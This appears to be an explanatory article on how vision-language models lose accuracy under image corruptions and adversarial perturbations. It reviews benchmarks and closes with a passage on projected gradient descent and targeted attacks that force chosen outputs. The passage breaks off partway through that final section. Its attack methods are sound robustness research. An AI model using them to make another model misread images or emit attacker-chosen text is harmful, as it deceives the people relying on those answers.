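# Vulnerability of vision-language models to image perturbations, and what small evaluation samples can show

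## What are image perturbations, and how is their effect on a model measured?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to identify what a photograph shows, read scanned forms or describe street scenes. An image perturbation is a change to the image's pixels while the text stays the same. The change can be accidental, such as blur from a moving camera, or computed deliberately to make the model fail. Researchers measure the effect by asking the model the same questions about the original and altered images and comparing the answers. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as an altered image and what counts as a failure.

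### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that many attack studies use, has a simple pipeline. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives its dimensions:

1. The software pads the picture to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture is now a list of 338,688 numbers, whatever size the original had.
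2. The square divides into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, each 14 pixels on a side.
3. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns each of the 576 patches into a vector: a long list of numbers that represents the patch in its surroundings. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions.
4. The connector, a much smaller network, converts each vector into a visual token. A visual token has the same length as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) explains for the first version of LLaVA.
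5. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the question and writes the answer one token at a time.

Newer models keep this outline and differ mostly in how they handle image size. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 resizes images to 896 × 896 pixels and averages 4,096 patch vectors down to 256 tokens, so each token covers 56 × 56 pixels. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) describes how some models cut a large image into tiles and add a shrunken overview. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL accepts images at varying resolutions and merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

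Image perturbations alter pixels before the image reaches the encoder. Camera blur and compression are already in the file when it is resized, while a researcher running an attack can also alter the resized array directly. In both cases, an altered pixel first changes the numbers in its own patch. The encoder then mixes information between patches, so the effect can spread to many visual tokens. The language model receives the image only through these tokens, so if they represent the wrong scene, it can write a fluent answer about that scene.

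In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations against the vision encoder alone, without using the language model, and the captions still went badly wrong. The damage was selective, however. They perturbed an image of two sheep so that the encoder matched it less closely to the words "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA then gave wrong answers about the sheep but still answered correctly about other parts of the scene.

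### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a change to an image that nobody chose with the model in mind. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists fifteen corruptions with their everyday causes, including noise from low light, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, frost on the lens and the artefacts of JPEG compression. An adversarial perturbation is a change that makes the model fail and that somebody found using that model or a similar one.

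Whether a perturbation is adversarial or a corruption depends on how it was chosen, not on how visible it is. Fog that hides half the scene is a corruption, and so is random noise of two brightness steps, which no person could notice. A shift of the same strength is adversarial if a program picked it for its effect on the model.

The distinction matters because studies of the two kinds answer different questions. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an image and $y$ for the right answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who worked with image classifiers, define corruption robustness as

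$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P(f(c(x))=y)\right],$$

which is the accuracy averaged over corruptions $c$ from some set $C$. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the accuracy under the worst perturbation $\delta$ that stays within a small limit $b$. (Attacks on vision-language models usually search for a fresh $\delta$ for every image, which makes the worst case worse still.) So a corruption study asks about typical conditions and an attack study asks about the worst case. A model can do well on the average and have a worst case near zero. In the other direction, a terrible worst case gives no information about how often an ordinary user will run into trouble.

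The average has its own weakness, since it depends on which corruptions are in the set $C$ and how they are weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich want the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark gives its fifteen types equal weight. Some measurements fall between an average and a worst case. For example, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) ran models on 133 kinds and strengths of altered image and reported, among other figures, the largest loss for each model. Nobody designed any of the 133 against a model, so each one is a corruption, but picking out the largest loss after seeing the results is a step towards a worst case.

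### The perturbation budget

Attack studies limit how much an image may be changed, because an attacker with no limit could replace it with a different image, and a wrong answer would then not show a weakness in the model. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the most that any single pixel value may change. It requires that $|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every colour value $i$ of every pixel, where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one.

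Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers write the budget as a fraction of that scale. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, a budget of 4/255 allows red values from 116 to 124, green from 60 to 68 and blue from 196 to 204, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. The pixel can therefore take 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 different colours, all close to the original. The attacker's power comes from being able to change all 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 picture at once, each independently.

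Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, judged perturbations at 2/255 to be completely imperceptible and thought a user who paid close attention could notice them at 4/255. Papers from 2026 still use budgets in this range, such as 2/255 and 4/255 in *SmoothShift* and 4/255 and 8/255 in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Some studies use much larger budgets. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, included a budget of 255/255, which permits any image at all. Corruptions have no ε. Benchmarks grade them by severity instead, with five levels in Hendrycks and Dietterich and three for most types in VLM-RobustBench. A severity level can't be converted into a budget.

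The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Fox and colleagues, for instance, assumed an attacker who wants to make the answer worse in any way, knows everything about the model and can change only the image. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with full access to the model's weights and to its gradients, which measure how each pixel value affects the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another.

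### The basic measures, on ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each about a different image, under three conditions: with the original image, an adversarially perturbed version of it, and no image.

| Questions | Original image | Perturbed image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | right | right | right |
| 3, 4 | right | right | wrong |
| 5, 6, 7 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | right | right |
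| 9, 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered images, is 70%. Accuracy under attack, which papers often call robust accuracy, is 50%. The accuracy drop is the difference, 20 percentage points.

The 20-point drop on ten questions is a net loss of two correct answers, but four answers changed, because the model lost questions 5, 6 and 7 and gained question 8. Question 8 might be "Is there a clock in the room?" The model misreads the original picture and answers "no", and the perturbation happens to change its answer to "yes", which it would have guessed without seeing the picture. Such gains also occur in real data. Saxena and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored higher on altered images than on clean ones when they averaged over all 133 settings of an exam-style benchmark. Their figures imply a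 gain of about half a percentage point, or two to three questions out of 532.

The no-image baseline is accuracy with the question alone, here 30%. It shows how much there was to lose. The original images are worth 40 points to this model, a difference that Saxena and colleagues call visual gain, and the perturbation wipes out half of it. They express the loss as a ratio,

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{accuracy drop}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{no-image baseline}} \times 100\%.$$

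At 100% the picture has stopped helping. Above 100% the model would do better with no picture.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, so it changes with the goal. If the goal is to turn a right answer wrong, only the seven questions the model first got right count as attempts, and three successes make 43%. If the goal is a wrong answer on any question, the rate is 50%, but two of those five successes are questions 9 and 10, which the model had already got wrong before the attack. Schlarmann and colleagues set a much harder goal in one experiment, where they picked six target texts and counted a success only when the model's output contained the exact text. The same model could have a low success rate on that goal and a high one on the easier goal.

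### Visual question answering and VQA v2

Much of the evidence on these models comes from visual question answering, in which the model gets an image and a question in ordinary language and has to give a short answer. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built the original dataset from about 205,000 photographs. They paid online workers to write three questions per photograph that would stump a "smart robot" but not a person, then collected answers to each question from ten other people. About 89% of the answers were one word.

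People disagree, so the score for an answer depends on how many of the ten gave it:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right).$$

According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official scoring code applies this formula to every group of nine people out of the ten and averages the results. An answer scores 0.3 if one person gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did. Before comparing answers, the code converts them to lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits, so "Two" matches "2". It does not recognise synonyms, so "joyful" scores 0 if all ten people wrote "happy".

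Accuracy on this task is therefore an average of partial credits, and 100% is not achievable in practice. In the test by Agrawal and colleagues, people who saw the picture scored 83.30%, while those who saw only the question still scored 40.81%.

A model could score well on some questions in the original VQA dataset by guessing. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. To fix this, they built a second version, VQA v2. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one where the same question had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture must then get at least one of the pair wrong. However, workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and for about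 9% the new majority answer was the same as the old one. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, 214,000 of them in the validation set.

Models can still answer some VQA v2 questions correctly without seeing the image, though less often than on the original VQA dataset. A question-only model that Goyal and colleagues trained on VQA v2 in 2016 scored 43.01%. In *SmoothShift*, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scores 76.40% on clean VQA v2 images and 30.34% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, a drop of 46 points. The attacked score is lower than the question-only model's, which suggests that the perturbed images misled LLaVA. A firm conclusion would require LLaVA's own score without images.

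### Three claims a study can make

The same table of right and wrong answers can support three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that a failure exists, because one reproducible example is enough. The picture of the two sheep already shows that a perturbation can make LLaVA misdescribe an image. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a better attack might have found one.

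A failure rate describes a whole population of images and questions, but the study tested only a few of them. The rate applies only to that population and, in an attack study, to the attack and budget that the researchers used. It also needs a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values given the data. In the ten-question example, the model lost three of its seven correct answers, or 43%, but seven answers are too few to expect the same rate over the next thousand.

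It is usually hardest to establish which of two models fails more. Both models need to be tested on the same questions with equally strong attacks. The comparison also has to account for their clean accuracy, since a model that starts at 40% cannot drop by more than 40 points, however fragile it is. The difference between two models' drops is also often smaller than either drop. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and both start at 70% accuracy. Under attack, the first loses three correct answers and gains one, while the second loses two and gains one. The second model's accuracy drops by 10 points and the first's by 20, but a single question accounts for the difference.

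## How much accuracy is lost to ordinary blur, noise and resizing?

Most ordinary corruptions lower a vision-language model's accuracy by a few points at most. A small group lowers it by 8 to 34 points, including some that would barely hinder a person. Results from several 2025 and 2026 benchmarks are mostly consistent in showing large losses from blur and local distortion, but they conflict on noise and compression.

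### The benchmarks

VLM-RobustBench covers the most kinds of image change, 49 in all. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 of them at three severities and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, at only one, which makes 133 settings. In the March 2026 version, they tested eleven open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main averages come from the nine models that answered directly, and exclude the two that reasoned at length first. For the ICML conference, they extended the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reached the same main conclusions.

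The multiple-choice questions come from MMBench, which has general questions about what an image shows, and MMMU-Pro, which has ten-option exam questions from subjects such as art, economics and pharmacy. Saxena and colleagues report using a fifth of each, or 869 MMBench questions and 532 MMMU-Pro questions. But their MMMU-Pro scores suggest that they used fewer than 532. One model's clean accuracy of 31.5% is impossible with 532 questions, because 167 right answers give 31.4% and 168 give 31.6%. All nine clean scores are possible with 324 questions.

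Other studies made different trade-offs between models, questions and corruptions. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) crossed 40 corruptions with 34 abilities to make MLLM-IC, which also has a small version with 50 questions per ability. For Bench-C, *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) recorded how confident each model was as well as whether it was right. *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) tested only LLaVA-1.5 but used thousands of questions, about text in photographs (TextVQA-C) and about objects and their positions (GQA-C). *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduced OCR-Robust, whose questions require reading a document, receipt, chart or table and then reasoning about it.

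| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Corruptions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RobustBench | 11 | 869 and 532 (as reported) | 49 kinds, 133 settings | Worst drop per model: 26 to 34 points on MMBench, 6 to 23 on MMMU-Pro |
| MLLM-IC, small version | 11 | 1,700 | 40 kinds, 5 severities | Average accuracy falls from 65.0% to 60.1% |
| Bench-C | 13 | 849 | 19 kinds, 5 severities | Average drop per model: 4.0 to 11.5 points |
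| TextVQA-C and GQA-C | 1 | 5,000 and 12,578 | 19 kinds, 5 severities | From 57.5% and 62.5% to about 45% under the strongest pixelation |
| OCR-Robust | 18 | 812 | 5 kinds, 3 severities | Worst setting leaves 83% of clean accuracy on documents, 68% on charts, tables and diagrams |

The drops in the last column depend partly on how the questions and corruptions were chosen, so they do not rank the benchmarks by difficulty. Sui and colleagues started from about 4,000 questions and favoured those on which three small models changed their answers under corruption. Cheng and colleagues chose their five corruptions partly for the damage they did in a pilot. Both choices should make the drops larger than an ordinary mix of questions and corruptions would.

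### A few changes do most of the damage

On MMBench, the nine models that answer directly average about 88% accuracy before the images are changed. The table shows how much accuracy they lose under some of the changes. The averages for upsampling, elastic distortion, zoom blur, shot noise and downsampling come from the results reported per model or family.

| Change | What it does to the image | Average drop, points |
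|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high severity | enlarges it sixfold | 31 |
| Elastic distortion, high | bends it locally, like a reflection in water | 25 |
| Zoom blur, high | smears it outwards from the centre | 12 |
| Vertical flip | turns it upside down | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | makes a negative | 10.1 |
| Shot noise, high | adds the grain of a low-light photograph | 8.5 |
| Glass blur, low | shuffles neighbouring pixels and blurs them | 8.1 |
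| Downsampling, high | shrinks each side to 15% of its length | 7.4 |
| Greyscale | removes the colour | 3.2 |
| JPEG compression, high | discards fine detail to save space | 0.3 (Qwen3-VL), 0.6 (InternVL3.5) |

At low severity, accuracy fell by one point or less in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption. Even at high severity, it fell by more than ten points in only 38 of them.

Low-severity glass blur lowers accuracy far more than high-severity JPEG compression, even though the compression leaves visible blocks and smudges. From comparisons like this one, Saxena and colleagues conclude that visible severity predicts difficulty poorly. That is true between kinds of corruption, but within one kind, a stronger setting usually lowers accuracy more. The rank correlation between severity and accuracy drop averages 0.71 on MMBench. It averages only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, but most drops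 there are so small that chance could reorder them.

Comparing kinds of corruption also requires "low" and "high" to mean roughly the same thing for each, but Saxena and colleagues set the levels for each kind separately. In a pilot with 100 questions and six models, Cheng and colleagues adjusted 18 corruptions until each changed the image by the same amount on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look to people. At equal LPIPS distances, glass blur removed 44.5% of clean accuracy on average, Gaussian noise 11.9% and frost 2.0%. The pilot is small, but with differences this large, mismatched severity scales probably don't fully explain why some kinds of corruption reduce accuracy more than others.

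### What the accuracy drop leaves out

Turning the image upside down lowers accuracy by 10.3 points on MMBench and 4.2 on MMMU-Pro. Visual gain, the accuracy that the image adds, averages 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so models have far less accuracy to lose on MMMU-Pro when the image is corrupted. The smaller drop therefore does not show that models cope better with disturbed images in exam questions.

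Relative corruption error accounts for how much each benchmark depends on the image by dividing the drop in accuracy by the visual gain, which is the accuracy the image adds. High-severity upsampling lowers accuracy by 31 points on MMBench and 9 on MMMU-Pro, but these drops are 66% and 73% of the visual gain. The corruption therefore removes most of the image's contribution on both benchmarks, even though the MMMU-Pro drop looks moderate in absolute terms.

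The other correction is to split the drop into answers lost and answers gained. On MMBench, flipping the picture upside down changes 12.4% of all answers from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro, the figures are 8.3% and 4.1%. The flip therefore changes the outcome on nearly the same share of questions, 14.4% on MMBench and 12.4% on MMMU-Pro. The drop on MMMU-Pro is smaller mainly because more of the changes cancel out. A model that gets only about a third of the questions right has many wrong answers that a disturbance can correct by luck.

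Relative corruption error becomes unstable when visual gain is small. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, including the image raises accuracy by only 7.1 points and the worst corruption lowers it by 7.4, so the relative corruption error is above 100%. Saxena and colleagues describe such cases as "truly adversarial", but here the difference between the gain and the loss is only one or two questions.

Results from the two models that reason before answering suggest that part of the apparent robustness on MMMU-Pro came from models making little use of the image. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly, but its worst drop is 23.1 points, against 9.0. A more capable model can therefore look more fragile because it used the image more.

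### Lost spatial detail

Blur is the most harmful of the nine groups of corruption in MLLM-IC. In the benchmark's small version, Qiu and colleagues found that blur lowered average accuracy from 65.0% to 55.1%, and GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.5% to 53.6%. The loss also depends on the type of question. Increasing blur from the mildest to the strongest level cut the open model DeepSeek-VL's accuracy by 25% on recognising objects and their parts, and by 17% on judging where things are. That makes sense, because a blurred object may be hard to identify but still visible on the left of the picture.

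These blurs are all synthetic, so Qiu and colleagues checked whether they resemble real blur. They took 4,913 sharp photographs, each paired with a really blurred counterpart, and applied synthetic motion blur to the sharp ones. They then compared the three sets using FID, which measures the distance between collections of images in a neural network's representation. The synthetically blurred photographs were closer to the really blurred ones (15.9) than the sharp photographs were (22.9). This is some evidence that the synthetic blur looks realistic, but models would need to be asked questions about the really blurred photographs to show whether they lose as much accuracy on them.

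In VLM-RobustBench, glass blur generally reduces accuracy most at its lowest severity. Accuracy for the InternVL family falls by 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high, and the other families mostly show the same order. The severity scale may be the cause. Saxena and colleagues list only blur strength as changing between levels. If the pixel shuffling stays the same, the stronger settings would smooth over jagged fragments that the weakest leaves sharp, making the low-severity version the most disruptive.

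Resizing produces the largest drop in the benchmark and the hardest to interpret. Shrinking each side to 15% of its length discards about 98% of the pixels and lowers accuracy by 5 to 10 points across the four families. Enlarging each side sixfold lowers the accuracy of individual models by 26 to 34 points, although enlargement alone discards nothing. Gemma 3 normally resizes every image to the same dimensions, which should undo most of the enlargement. The software probably did more than enlarge the image. If it also cropped the result to the original frame, for example, only one thirty-sixth of the scene would remain, and people could not answer many of the questions either.

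Saxena and colleagues specify the operation only by its scale factors of 1.5, 3 and 6, so it would be unsafe to quote 34 points as the accuracy lost to ordinary resizing. A cleaner test would change only the resolution. *Res-Bench*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, presents a benchmark built for that purpose, with 14,400 samples across 12 resolutions.

### Misread text

Blur can make a 3 look like an 8, so that every later step of the reasoning uses the wrong number, whereas a blurred dog is still recognisable. Usama and colleagues found that the mildest zoom blur cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 57.5% to about 49%, and the strongest cut it to 45%.

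They argue that some corruptions, including reduced contrast, hurt accuracy more on text than on objects. Their own results don't support this for contrast. The strongest contrast change lowers accuracy more on objects (from 62.5% to 52.7%) than on text (from 57.5% to 51.6%). Between the mildest and strongest settings, objects also lose slightly more, 6.3 points against 5.8. They also contradict themselves on how glass blur affects text, calling it the best tolerated blur in one place and one of the two worst in another.

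OCR-Robust gives clearer evidence that the layout of the text matters. Cheng and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under its worst setting by its clean accuracy. The ratio averages 0.83 on documents, scene text and similar images, and 0.68 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. On that second group, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest clean accuracy, 78.2%, but falls to about 49% under its worst setting. Google's Gemini-3-Flash falls from 71.5% to about 61%, also under its worst setting.

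One of the most damaging changes shifts the red, green and blue layers by 3 to 5 pixels relative to one another, as in a badly aligned print. At the strongest setting, several models lose over 40% of their clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams. Cheng and colleagues think these images depend on fine visual cues. Reading a chart may require matching a thin line to its colour in the legend, for instance, with no surrounding sentence to help recover what the shift has obscured.

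Two obvious remedies did not work reliably. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams from 49% to 76%, but the share of clean accuracy it kept under its worst setting fell from 63% to 59%. GPT-5.1 scored 52.9% on clean documents when it was given text extracted by separate software, and 60.6% when it was given the image. On charts, tables and diagrams, it scored 26.4% with the extracted text and 49.7% with the image.

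Real photographs often have more than one defect. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on document questions with pairs of corruptions. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects, while other pairs lowered it by about the sum or less. The test covered one model at one severity, but it suggests that adding up single-corruption results can badly underestimate the effect of some combinations.

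### Reversed orientation and colour

Flipping an image vertically preserves every pixel but lowers MMBench accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions do at high severity. Mirroring the image lowers accuracy by 6.9 points. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on objects being the usual way up, which is plausible because most photographs show them that way.

However, the questions and answer key stayed the same when the pictures were altered. A mirror image swaps left and right, so a model that correctly describes where a dog is in the flipped picture is marked wrong. A negative turns a white car black, but the correct answer in the key is still white. Part of the 10-point loss from colour inversion must therefore come from questions whose true answer changed. Measuring only the models' own errors would require removing the questions about position and colour or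 correcting their answers in the key.

### Answers from the question alone

A model still picks an option when the image is useless. Without any image, the nine models average about 41% on MMBench and 24% on MMMU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would give 10%.

Some of these answers are legitimate. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the OCR-Robust questions without the images, it answered about 17% correctly. Many of those questions contained all the numbers needed, and in one case the currency abbreviation "RM" was enough to infer Malaysia. After removing such cases, they suspected that the model might have seen some of the remaining questions in training. These made up 10% of the document questions and about 5% of the others. Either way, if a model can answer a question without the image, it will probably still answer correctly when the image is corrupted, so a benchmark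 with more of these questions will show smaller drops in accuracy.

When a model's accuracy on damaged images falls towards the no-image baseline, the model may be guessing from the question or misreading the image. Accuracy alone can't show which, but the wrong answers should differ. A model that is guessing from the question should mostly choose the same option with the damaged image as with no image, whereas a model that is misreading the image should often choose a different one.

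### Changed confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals doubt, because a person can then check it. Sui and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that each model gave to the options. They measured uncertainty $S$ as the spread of those probabilities, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal on all). The calibration error $C$ of an answer is the distance between the probability of the chosen option and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% probability has an error of 0.9, and one given with 40% has an error of 0.4. Their Robustness Alignment Score combines the changes in both:

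$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises a rise in calibration error. The second adds a penalty when the model also becomes more certain, and the third penalises a model that becomes less certain although its calibration has improved.

On damaged images, uncertainty and calibration error (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its correctness) both rose on average for all 13 models. For Qwen2.5-VL, uncertainty rose from 0.12 to 0.19 and calibration error from 0.32 to 0.43. Under heavy snow, some of mPLUG-Owl3's answers became both more confident and more wrong, so anyone who uses confidence to decide what to check would be more likely to miss them.

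The score proposed by Sui and colleagues adds little to accuracy for comparing models, although they present it as revealing differences that accuracy misses. Eight of the 13 models have the same rank on both measures, none moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation is 0.96. The score is more useful for judging small gains in accuracy, such as Idefics3's rise from 56.0% to 56.7% under light spatter. In every case where a mild corruption raised accuracy, the score was still negative, which suggests that the gains came from luck rather than clearer images.

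### Noise, compression and geometry

Saxena and colleagues say that models often handle noise well, but their results show this for only some model families. Strong shot noise lowers accuracy by 5.1 points for Qwen3-VL and 5.6 for Molmo2, compared with 12.4 for InternVL3.5 and 12.9 for Gemma 3. In MLLM-IC, the average loss from noise is 7.0 points, which is in the middle of its nine groups. In tests by Usama and colleagues, the strongest Gaussian noise lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 62.5% to below 50% on objects, and only from 57.5% to about 53% on text. These results are consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that noise is milder than blur at a similar visible strength, but they do not support calling noise harmless.

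The studies disagree more about compression. JPEG compression lowers accuracy by less than one point in the two model families for which Saxena and colleagues give averages, and Usama and colleagues also found small losses. In MLLM-IC, compression is the second most harmful group of corruptions, lowering accuracy by 8.8 points. The studies tested different models and different corruptions. Qiu and colleagues define compression broadly, as changes that save space by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and set the top severity of some corruptions at the limit of what people can still recognise. The strongest JPEG setting in VLM-RobustBench, a quality of 20, is well short of that limit.

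Geometric changes lower accuracy the least of any group in MLLM-IC, by 1.1 points, while elastic distortion lowers it by 25 points in VLM-RobustBench. Much of this contradiction comes from the labels. Qiu and colleagues use "geometric" only for transformations that apply uniformly to the whole image. They count local warping as a change of shape, which lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. Models can apparently tolerate shifting or tilting of the whole image much better than local warping.

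### Do distorted patches explain the losses?

Saxena and colleagues propose that the errors begin when the vision encoder splits the image into patches. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange the contents of a patch, so it no longer resembles the patches the encoder was trained on. Darkening and compression leave edges in place, so the encoder can still recognise them.

This explanation fits the contrast between glass blur and JPEG compression, but it fits several of their own results badly. Colour inversion lowers accuracy as much as turning the picture upside down, even though it moves nothing in the image. Solarisation, which inverts only the brighter pixels, also moves nothing, yet it lowers accuracy by 5.6 points at low severity. Strong shot noise also lowers accuracy while leaving edges in place. If the explanation is broadened to include other ways of making patches unfamiliar,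 it covers any corruption that lowers accuracy and no longer predicts which ones will.

Usama and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on spatial frequency, which distinguishes coarse patterns, such as a large shape, from fine ones, such as the edge of a letter. They argue that encoders of this type favour coarse patterns. Compression mainly removes fine detail and does little harm, while impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) adds false fine detail and does a lot. Blur fits this explanation poorly, because it also mainly removes fine detail but is often among the most harmful corruptions. They answer that reading and recognising objects require some of that detail. This may be true, but they added it to the explanation after seeing the results.

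There is also evidence of a more general failure in the encoder. Bao and colleagues found that the vectors CLIP produces for different images become more alike as corruption gets stronger, according to the survey of earlier work in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The language model would then have less information to tell scenes apart, whether or not any patch looked strange.

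*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2026) comes closer to a causal test, because the researchers changed the encoder. They tested five medical models on five types of medical image and reported "severe degradation" under corruption. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions at five severities to five datasets. They then took BioMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP that matches images with text, and trained small additions to its visual encoder on a few images of each type. Robustness improved, so at least part of the problem is in the encoder. Because the training images were all clean, the encoder cannot have improved by learning what distorted patches look like, which counts against the narrowest version of the patch explanation.

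A direct test would keep the visible damage constant and change only where it falls relative to the patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses patches 14 pixels wide. A researcher could cut its input into squares of that size and swap some neighbours, first with the cuts along the patch borders and then with the cuts 7 pixels off. Both pictures would look about equally scrambled to a person, but every patch in the first would still contain an intact piece of the original, while many patches in the second would contain a seam. If unfamiliar patches cause the errors, the second picture should lower accuracy much more.

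Another experiment would run the model on a blurred image but replace the visual tokens for the object in question with those from the clean image. If the answer recovers, and replacing the same number of tokens elsewhere does not help, the damaged tokens caused the error. Training could then test whether the encoder fails because the blur is unfamiliar. If so, extra training on glass-blurred images should improve its accuracy on glass blur more than an equal amount of extra training on clean images. If the blur has instead erased the information, the training will help little. People's scores on the same altered images would help to identify images where the information is gone, but Saxena and colleagues do not report any.

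## What can a deliberately crafted perturbation do?

Researchers with full access to LLaVA-1.5 can make it fail on nearly every question by changing each pixel value by at most 4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. They can also make it write a sentence they chose in advance. Attackers without such access do less damage, but in one study they still lowered the accuracy of three closed models from 2025 by 11 to 22 percentage points, using larger pixel changes. Special training restores much of the lost accuracy but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

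### Projected gradient descent

Most of the attacks in this section use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close relative. The attacker first picks a loss, a number that rises as the model gets closer to failing. A common choice is the loss that developers minimise in training, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Starting from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, the attacker repeats three steps:

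1. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
2. Move every pixel value by one small, fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Wherever a value has moved too far from the original, set it to the nearest permitted value.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, write the update as

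$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right),$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value.

For example, a pixel's red value might start at 120, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. If the gradient is positive every time, the value reaches 124 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 125, so the projection returns it to 124. If changes to other pixels later make the gradient negative, the value starts to fall.

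A rough calculation shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a unit change in any of $n$ pixel values changes the loss by $g$, up or down. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, the effects add up to $n\varepsilon g$. If every value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon g$. The computed perturbation is therefore stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 580 for the 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 picture. Real models are less regular, but the same logic explains why a computed perturbation can make a model fail at a size where random noise is usually harmless.

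An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces an output the attacker chose. For a targeted attack, the loss measures how improbable the chosen output is, and the attacker changes the pixels to lower this loss, so the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus.

Attackers can also compute the loss from the vision encoder's vectors alone, as Cui and colleagues did. They then alter the image to move its vectors away from those of the original or towards those of another image. This takes much less computation, because the encoder is usually a small part of the model.

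### Attacks with full access

The usual reference point is the 2024 Robust CLIP study, in which Schlarmann and colleagues attacked two open models, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, with full access to both. For each question, they ran a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, aiming in turn at several of the answers that people had given. They then ran more computationally intensive attacks on the questions that the model had not yet failed.

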